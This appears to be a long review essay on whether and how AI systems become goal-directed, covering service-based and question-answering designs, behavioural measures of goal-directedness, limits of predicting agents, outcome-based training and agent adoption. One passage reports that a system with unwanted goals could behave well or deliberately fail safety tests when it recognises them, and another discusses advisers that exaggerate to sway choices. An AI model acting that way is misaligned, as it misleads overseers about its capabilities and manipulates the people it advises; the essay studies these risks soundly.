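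He also suggested dividing a long task between services that each work for an hour. One service could plan how to reach a goal, and another could carry out the next step and leave instructions for the service after it. Developers would train each service only on the results of its own hour, so none would be optimising for the long term, though each might pursue a goal within its hour.

Shah also suggested a system that would accept goals in ordinary language, interpret them with common sense, and let people change their instructions. It would follow human norms, which he thought were probably much easier to learn than human values. He claimed that nobody knew enough to rule such systems out, though he didn't claim to know how to build them.

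Jenner and Treutlein reply to proposals like these that the person and the system together are still goal-directed. A manager who wants to dominate a market can pursue that goal for ten years with a system that starts afresh every morning. If the danger comes from what it takes to achieve a difficult objective, it may make little difference whether the person or the system keeps track of that objective.

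But the division does make some difference, because a system whose goal lasts until the evening has less reason to prevent the manager from changing her plans next week. Keeping the long-term goal with the manager therefore makes the system less likely to resist its owner, though it does less to prevent the owner from approving a harmful plan.

Wei Dai objected that designs which keep people involved inherit the problems of human judgement, including the risk that people are manipulated or that their values gradually change. Shah replied that any goal given to an AI system has to come from people, so it would carry the same weaknesses. Dai answered that a system could instead aim at what idealised humans would want. Corrupting real people later couldn't ruin that goal, but the system's makers would have to get it right at the start.

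### Services instead of an agent

K. Eric Drexler, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, applied the idea of limited services to the whole economy. He argued that a single agent that can do any kind of mental work and keep improving itself would offer no compelling value. He therefore disputed the expectation that competition will lead people to build artificial general intelligence in that form. Customers want particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and no single service needs every ability. The economy as a whole needs a general way to develop new services, and people can increasingly automate that work too.

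Drexler called this *comprehensive AI services*. It includes agents, but as products with limited jobs. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, would contain separate components for seeing, planning and understanding speech. Developers could test each component, compare it with competing versions and reuse it elsewhere.

Drexler also argued that the harder developers optimise a system for a limited task, the less freedom it has to do unexpected things, although people often assume the opposite. His reason was that activity that doesn't help with the task wastes resources. He wrote that components optimised in this way would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". For example, a translation program that spent part of its computing power on plans to influence politicians would lose out to one that spent it all on translation.

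This works well for translation, where influencing politicians doesn't improve the result. It works less well if the task is to make as much money as possible, since influencing politicians may be an efficient way to do that. Drexler himself said that systems with open-ended goals, such as maximising money, would be particularly difficult to deal with.

#### Curing cancer without a single agent

Drexler tested his view on a task that seems to call for a very broad agent. In an earlier paper, Soares imagined someone telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't forbid the system from stealing resources, covering the planet in robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments.

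Drexler replied that biomedical research is many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, reviewing competing proposals and dividing money between them. Patients, doctors, regulators and legislators also have a say. Different AI systems could automate different parts of the work, and others could predict which proposals people would object to. He argued that human oversight would be part of the task rather than an outside obstacle, because law and medical ethics already require it and it is how researchers find out what people want.

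This is a good reason to think that a hospital or a drug company could benefit from powerful AI without handing everything over to one agent. It is less clear that the separate systems would be harmless together. Drexler acknowledged that connected services might together behave like an agent nobody had intended to build, and called for more research on how to avoid this.

#### Who needs to decide quickly

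Having a clerk approve every decision became extremely expensive as the system around her got faster. Drexler accepted that competition would drive people to hand such decisions over to machines. A person can't respond quickly enough to control a missile defence system, or to trade against computers that buy and sell in fractions of a second.

He thought strategic decisions were different, because quality matters more than speed. If a company's board takes a day to choose a strategy for the next 90 days, the choice takes up only about 1% of the time. A strategy that took years to prepare can also include very fast responses. For example, officials have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, but it allows for an immediate counterattack. And an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so in an emergency a leader could scan the list and choose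 by instinct.

Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority, because the risks would grow and the benefits would shrink as they delegated higher-level decisions. He accepted that leaders could approve strategies with a great deal of flexibility for extraordinary events. However, a more flexible strategy leaves more decisions to the system, so leaders could keep their formal authority while making fewer of the important decisions.

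Whether the person is really in charge depends partly on how developers train the system to give advice. Suppose that a treatment cures 90% of the patients who take it. If the system describes it honestly, half of them accept it, but if the system exaggerates, 80% do. Developers could score the advice in two ways:

| Score | Honest advice | Exaggerated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients who accept the treatment and recover | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |
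| Share who recover, among those who accept | 90% | 90% |

Only the first score rewards exaggeration. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Drexler's claim that developers can optimise a system to find good options without optimising it to get people to accept them. The biased adviser in the delegation model exaggerated because it cared which decision the baker made, and scores of the second kind would remove that motive.

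A company that earns money only when patients accept its treatments will still be tempted to use the first score. Drexler recognised that competition might favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

#### What if somebody builds the agent anyway?

Drexler's most important concession is that somebody would probably build an AGI agent without needing one, unless others actively prevented it. Many people dream of creating AGI, and services powerful enough to automate AI research would also make such an agent easier to build. He saw no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents.

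He answered that the agent would arrive in a world already full of very capable services, some of which could help with security and with controlling the agent. That might make it less threatening. But this argument is about defence and doesn't depend on buyers preferring modest systems. Even if nearly every customer chose limited services, a few people with other motives might still create the danger.

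### A machine that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, also wants useful AI without agency, but he is much less confident that the market will provide it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say leading AI companies are increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost every task people do. That is already quite different from the economy Grace sketched in 2022. They argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic and autonomous systems. They also cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has invested in it.

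Their alternative is *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. They divide agency into three ingredients, each of which is a matter of degree:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.
- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome in the world over another.

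"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" claims that a system needs intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goals to pose the dangers it describes, so removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control. Its proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have very limited affordances and no goals.

This use of "goal-directedness" is narrower than Jenner and Treutlein's. For Bengio and colleagues, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that has only learned how likely various labels are for a photograph has no goal, however reliably it gets them right. It would have a preference if its developers artificially gave one label twice the weight of another. In Jenner and Treutlein's behavioural sense, the labelling program could count as goal-directed even without that weighting, because it reliably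 produces correct labels.

#### Averaging over explanations

Scientist AI would have two parts. A *world model* would produce theories that might explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An *inference machine* would use those weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question.

Suppose that two theories about a new chemical explain the data equally well. One implies a 30% chance that releasing it would poison a river, and the other implies no chance at all. A system that simply picked one of the theories might report that the release was safe. Scientist AI would average them:

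0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0% = 15%.

If the users had decided to block any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, they would block this one.

Bengio and colleagues want each question to have a single correct probability, so that the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. But a prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted system forecasts that a candidate will win an election, some people who would have voted against her might stay at home. Several forecasts could each come true once people had heard them, and a system that could choose between them could influence the election. They propose asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. The system would also start afresh with every question and keep no memory in which it could store a plan.

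Such a machine could still be very useful to scientists. Two theories about a drug might both predict that it will lower a patient's temperature, but make different predictions about whether it will work without a certain enzyme. Testing the drug without the enzyme can then distinguish between the theories, while measuring only temperature can't. Scientist AI would look for experiments that distinguish between theories, since these are likely to reduce uncertainty the most, and people could carry them out.

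In 2025 this was a research plan. Researchers had tried some of the methods in particular scientific fields, on theories short enough for fairly small neural networks to produce, but Bengio and colleagues said no one had yet shown how to make them work on a larger scale.

#### How to turn it into an agent

A customer who wanted an agent could build one from Scientist AI without redesigning it. She could ask it what someone should do to achieve her goal, have other software carry out the answer, describe the result in her next question, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a user might do it by accident. The person in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so a company would have the same reason to replace her with software as it had to remove the clerk.

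They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, which would estimate how likely a question or answer is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. It could also check the actions of ordinary agents, if it was at least as capable as they were. Customers might prefer this to a machine that only answers questions, because they would keep much of an agent's usefulness.

But somebody has to decide how much risk is too high. A company that sets the limit for its own agent has more reason to block actions that would damage the company than actions that would mainly hurt other people. Bengio and colleagues don't expect technical measures to be enough. They call for laws, regulation and international treaties, and hope that countries will agree on these more easily if they can get many of the benefits of AI without building agents.

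## Can goal-directedness be read off from behaviour?

A treaty that allowed AI but restricted agents would need inspectors who could tell which systems pursue goals, and they might have little evidence except the systems' behaviour. Anyone who applies Jenner and Treutlein's definition has much the same problem. Researchers don't yet agree even on what an AI agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, warn that very different systems may be called agents in published evaluations. Since 2024, though, several groups have tried to measure goal-directedness, while others have argued that no objective measure is possible.

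### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that assuming so helps people predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), quantifies how much that assumption helps. It compares a prediction of the system's actions that assumes it is pursuing a particular goal with one that assumes it acts at random.

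Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a goal to test and write it as a utility function, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every possible level of skill. For each level, take the most random behaviour that achieves the required average utility, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. ("Entropy" in the name is a measure of randomness.)
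3. Find the level of skill that best predicts what the mouse really does.
4. Subtract the score that a purely random prediction would have earned.

For a single decision with n available actions, the second step gives

P(action) = e^(β × EU(action)) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × EU) over all n actions),

where EU is expected utility and β (beta) stands for skill. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more often. The measure is then

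MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n)].

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best β is the one that gives that choice a probability of exactly 90%. The average of ln P is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33. Treating the choice as a coin flip would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.37 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm, ln.

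| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Average of ln P, at the best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.33 | 0.37 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that behaviour is goal-directed rather than random. Ten choices by a mouse that never errs favour the cheese hypothesis over the coin by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. Ten choices by the mouse that is right 90% of the time typically favour it by only about 40 to 1. Larger problems can provide more evidence. For ten decisions with four options each, the highest possible score is 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9.

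The last row of the table looks odd because a mouse that nearly always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that nearly always runs towards it. The scores match because both mice's behaviour is just as strongly related to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

### Steady aim and reliable success

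MEG measures how consistently a system aims, which is different from how reliably it succeeds. Suppose a cat snatches the cheese 19 times out of 20 before the mouse can reach it. A mouse that always heads for the cheese still scores the full 0.69, because going towards the cheese is the better choice. But it eats only 5% of the time, so Jenner and Treutlein would not call it goal-directed towards eating cheese. Now suppose there is cheese at both ends and no cat. A mouse that tosses a coin to choose an end eats every time, but its MEG is 0.

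MacDermott and colleagues found a version of the second effect when they simulated an agent crossing a 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff, with a wind that blew it one square off course on 30% of its moves. The agent always followed the best possible policy. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent's goal-directedness score fell, because more ways of behaving would have done well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

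They also ran a program that searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The best function's score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the enlarged goal. A narrower goal, consisting of only those squares, therefore predicted its moves better than the goal it had been given.

MEG therefore takes account of how hard an objective is, which the reliability definition leaves for a separate judgement. But it is much harder to apply. It requires running alternative policies in the same environment, not just watching the system, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become impractical for large problems. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer thinks to test. If a system's own actions can count as the outcome, every policy that never varies its choice gets the highest possible score, including the policy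 of Shah's twitching robot. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces is uninformative.

### Skills that models leave unused

A low success rate can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses on a task. Their formula is

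goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's measured abilities would give 18, and the model actually averages 17. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with weak abilities scores 1 if it uses them fully, even if its towers are poor.

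The hard part is finding out what full use of its abilities would achieve. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that they could split into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part equally well there. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

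- *Information gathering:* measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- *Cognitive effort:* given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute:* solve the same puzzle and then build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined:* do all of this without being given the heights.

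Measuring repeatedly makes a model much more accurate. If two blocks are 9 and 9.5 centimetres high, a model that measures each once will identify the taller one about 65% of the time. If it measures each nine times, it will be right about 87% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task and each part. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, it was unclear from the results whether they fell short at all. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each, and then used the readings it already had.

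The goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the models would start again. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities would have allowed.

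Conversation length does not fully explain the results, although a long conversation can make a model perform worse. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

They acknowledge another explanation that is harder to exclude, which is that developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal effectively, but the experiment measures only how fully it pursues the goal in the prompt.

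The cause may not matter much to someone buying a system, because a company that tested one of these models on each part of a job would still have overestimated how well it would do the whole job. This weakness in the reliability of early 2025 models may not apply to later ones. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies.

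### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one such reasoning model in more detail: GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They asked it to reach a goal square in a square grid with walls, moving one step at a time. The model could see the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to explore or remember. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

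The model chose a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. On open floor it never chose a bad move, but in the densest mazes a third of its moves were bad.

Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids by 90 degrees, reflected them, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal, all of which left the task equally hard. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This is fairly good evidence of what Nagel called plasticity, because a model that had only learned to drift towards the lower right would have done much worse on a rotated grid.

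Their next experiment separated two outcomes that usually go together. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It did so and reached the goal in all 100 runs. An observer could not tell from these runs alone whether the model was directed towards only the goal square or towards keys as well.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in about 99% of runs, but picked up the key in 17% of them. Its bad moves took it towards the key 75% of the time. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on identical grids without a key, though with about 100 runs of each kind the gap could be due to chance.

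Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress this association when the prompt gave it a different goal. By the reliability definition, the model is clearly goal-directed towards the goal square in these small grids. But its response to the key shows that the goal in the prompt doesn't explain all of its behaviour, and the researchers had to deliberately change the environment to discover this.

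### What probes of the model added

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. They trained *probes*, which are small programs that predict a particular fact from the numbers a neural network computes. They trained one probe to reconstruct the grid, square by square, from the model's internal state just before it began to reason.

The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It did badly on walls, but even in the largest grids its estimates of the model's position and the goal's were off by less than two squares on average. The model seemed to have a rough map of the grid that was most accurate about these two positions, which mattered most.

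The blurred map may explain some of the bad moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Judged only by the real grid, these moves would count as failures to pursue the goal, but they may have been sensible steps towards the goal as the model represented it. Some of the matches must be luck, though. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to the goal, so even a badly mistaken map would make a fair number of bad moves look right.

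The researchers also tried to read the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before it reasoned and 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to predict. The best result for five moves in a row was 7%, though guessing would be right only about 0.1% of the time.

A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal state with the corresponding parts from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the state in every layer at once, at particular points in the text. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. They describe these tests as preliminary and leave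 open whether the information the probes found causes the model's choices. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes intervening on a system to distinguish the appearance of goals from a mechanism that stores them.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue that all such measurements rest on a mistake. They think a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

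Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases are variations on the mouse. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a random walk looks the same as a perfect strategy. The same is true of a stone that supposedly wants cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. They worry that a careless definition would count all three as goal-directed. But MEG gives each of them 0, provided that all the available actions lead to equally good outcomes, because the goal then predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with the stone, and that testing a system's abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help with such cases. The reliability definition also excludes all three, because the system doesn't raise the chance of the outcome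 in any of them.

Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, or any cheese, or any food. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each of these goals fits everything the mouse has done, and an observer can always make the goal more specific by adding another condition.

A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate stage, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards that stage as towards the outcome. For example, if a shop's software can affect next month's sales only through the stock on the shelves, its MEG for the stock will be at least as high as its MEG for the sales. A safety inspector can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting a month, but the highest score doesn't identify the system's final goal.

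An observer can test competing descriptions of a system's goal by experiment, as Arghal and colleagues did with the key. With the mouse, the observer can replace the cheese with mozzarella or bread and see what it does. Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design environments freely could in principle identify a system's goal this way. The result assumes that the system pursues its goal perfectly and carries it unchanged into every new environment, which Arghal and colleagues think is unlikely to be true of language models. In practice, each experiment rules out some descriptions and leaves many others.

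This counts heavily against claims to have found *the* goal of a system, but it does little to weaken Jenner and Treutlein's argument, which requires only *some* objective that the system reliably achieves. The rival descriptions matter to that argument only when they lead to different predictions, and it is then useful to ask whether the conditions in which they differ fall within the tested range.

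Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then tried to train another program to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can do the same job. This evidence is limited because the networks were tiny and, as they acknowledge, the probing program may have been poorly designed for the task. Arghal and colleagues had more success reading a network's state while it was running. They found where the model located the goal square, but this doesn't show that the model was trying to reach it.

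Rajcic and Søgaard are still willing to treat the scores as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe many systems interacting in realistic simulations, but they concede that such simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for AI.

### Where the record runs out

Other objections, about what a system will do next, do affect the reliability definition. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If the first walks away, the second can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A full model would have to include what each mouse expects the other to expect, and it quickly becomes too large to compute. That is a problem for MEG, which treats one system at a time. An observer measuring only reliability can ignore what the mice think and count how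 often the first one gets the cheese. But that count applies to the rivals in the test, and a cleverer rival could change it.

A system might also try to mislead the observer. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with unwanted goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals. Its behaviour would then depend partly on whether it was being tested, and running more tests wouldn't help if it could recognise all of them as tests.

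Even an honest system with a known goal can be unpredictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves theorems about whether an observer can predict what a system will do in a new environment. The observer is assumed to have nearly every advantage. The system maximises expected utility, the observer can see the utility it receives, and the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions are exactly right in the environment where the observer has watched it.

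Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. From long experience it knows that A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so it prescribes B. Patients naturally have one of two levels of blood pressure, and 40% have the first. The AI now has to treat people who take a second drug, which gives everybody the first level. Bellot and colleagues construct two theories of how the treatments work. The theories agree about every result so far but disagree about the new patients:

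| Patients | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either theory | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first theory | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second theory | 80% | 40% |

An AI would prescribe B if it believed the first theory and A if it believed the second. We can't tell from the record which theory it believes.

The observer can still use the record to limit how much better or worse B could be than A. Of all ordinary patients, 40% both have the first level of blood pressure naturally and recover on B, so the AI must expect B to help at least that many. The equivalent group for A is 20%, but the AI might believe that A would also help all of the 60% who don't naturally have that level, once the drug had changed their blood pressure. A could then help as many as 80%, so B could be worse by 40 percentage points. By the same reasoning,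 B could be better by 80 points. Without any record, the difference could have been up to 100 points either way.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a choice if, and only if, some alternative beats it even in the worst case. This is more likely to be possible when the new condition was already common. If 95% of patients had naturally had the first level of blood pressure, only 5% would have been in doubt. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the range. But if the system learns that something relevant has changed without learning how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

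The limits widen under more realistic assumptions. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases that the measure counts as successes. The guaranteed worst case for B then grows from 40 points to 64. If nobody knows how the two are related, we again learn nothing from the record. Bellot and colleagues also show that we can't tell from behaviour whether a system means to be fair, if fairness means that it expects a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

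The medical AI may have been reliable with ordinary patients, but a system's reliability in familiar cases may not carry over to new ones, even when it has exactly the goal its makers intended. If the AI believed the second theory but the first were true, it would prescribe A to everyone on the second drug, and only 20% would recover.

Developers can reduce the problem by testing in more varied conditions, which also makes the reliability definition more informative. This works best for jobs that people already do in large numbers, such as delivering parcels or prescribing common drugs. It works much less well for objectives that humanity can't yet achieve, which are central to Jenner and Treutlein's argument. Anyone who calls a system goal-directed towards such an objective before it has succeeded is extrapolating from easier work.

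## What developers build and what customers pay for

A developer can reward an AI system for getting a job done without knowing which goal the system is pursuing, as long as the developer can check the result. Much of the training of recent AI models works this way, and so do some of the contracts under which companies sell them.

### Training on results

*Outcome-based training* rewards a model for a checked final result rather than for each step towards it. Suppose a developer gives a model a faulty program that fails some automatic tests and lets it make eight separate attempts at a repair. Two attempts pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. In one common method, the developer subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each, so the successes score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The training software then adjusts the model to make what it did in the successful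 attempts a little more likely and what it did in the failed ones a little less likely.

Grading only the result is quick, because a computer can run the tests in seconds, whereas a skilled programmer might need an hour to grade every step of a long repair. It also allows the model to find methods that nobody showed it, as AlphaGo did. The drawback is that every step of a successful attempt gets credit, so if the model took a long detour through irrelevant files, training makes that detour more likely too.

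Outcome-based training also needs a result that somebody can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. METR, a non-profit in California that tests what AI systems can do, published new results on this in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence about the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design a new test for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical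 arguments, though some of their other abilities were still improving exponentially.

The pressure to achieve outcomes has therefore been strongest where a computer can check the outcome. Firms can buy a model trained to produce working code, but not one trained to produce good ten-year strategies, since nobody can run thousands of attempts at a strategy and check each one a decade later.

This kind of training doesn't require a utility maximiser. A model that passes the tests through a collection of habits earns the same reward as one that searches through every possible repair. But a reward that depends only on the result doesn't limit how far the model should go to achieve it, and *Absolutist AI* predicts that the pressure towards maximising will return under those conditions.

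### Paying only for solved cases

Some sellers of customer-service software, including Intercom and Sierra, charge for each case their AI system resolves, whereas software companies have traditionally charged for each employee who uses the product.

A seller that charges per resolved case earns more when its system improves. Suppose it charges €1 for each resolved case and spends 30 cents on every case, resolved or not. If the system resolves 60 cases out of 100, the seller takes in €60, spends €30 and keeps €30. If it improves and resolves 70, the seller keeps €40, a third more. Under a fixed monthly fee, the same improvement would earn the seller nothing extra until the customer came to renew.

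The seller's incentives then depend heavily on what the contract counts as resolved. Suppose 60 of the 100 customers get their answer, 25 ask for a person and 15 give up and close the window. If the contract treats silence as success, the seller bills for 75 cases and could bill for more by making a person harder to reach. The delivery robot's log had the same problem, except that here the seller is paid for the outcome that is easier to record.

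Contracts like these fit Jenner and Treutlein's claim well, because the buyer pays for an outcome and doesn't care how the seller's system produces it. They do less to reward reliability. A hotel that pays for 80 resolved cases pays the same whether the other 20 ended with a transfer to the front desk or a refund to the wrong guest, so it needs another way to protect itself against mistaken refunds.

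### Which firms have bought agents

The best recent figures on demand come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, published as *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and early June 2026. It also reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

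Large companies are buying agents quickly, but most organisations don't yet use them widely in any one kind of work. The effect on profits is also modest so far. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* says 37% of respondents reported some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before.

The survey relies on companies' own answers, and the word "agent" covers very different products. A company could truthfully report that it was scaling agents if it used a language model for one step in a fixed sequence. Another might give the same answer about a system that decides for itself what to do next. The survey is good evidence that firms want software to do more of their work, but it shows little about how much initiative they want the software to have.

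Programming has gone further than most fields in adopting agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### How much freedom users allow

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each action, or the user can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, in Claude Code and in products other companies had built on Anthropic's models, to see how much freedom people gave the agents.

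People gave Claude Code more autonomy over time. Its longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggested that better models weren't the only cause and that people could already have given it more autonomy than they did. From August to December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in 5.4 times a session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

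People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that share rose as they got used to it. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have stopped checking every step in advance and started watching for trouble. Supervising this way costs less than having the clerk approve every decision, because it removes much of the delay that made her expensive.

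Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The company has an interest in selling more autonomy, and its staff are unusually skilled at using its products, but the numbers do fit the claim. They would also fit if users know better than the developer how much harm a mistake could do in their own work. A programmer might leave an agent alone for an hour with a hobby project but check every change it makes to her employer's payment system.

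### How long a task can be

Whether users are being too cautious depends on how reliable the systems are. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then tests an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

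A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the system runs. Anthropic made this point about its model Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours although even the longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. METR's tests also have no real consequences and nobody to consult, while in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

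Horizons have grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated in 2025 that horizons doubled every seven months. By November 2026, Newsroom America put the doubling time at four months.

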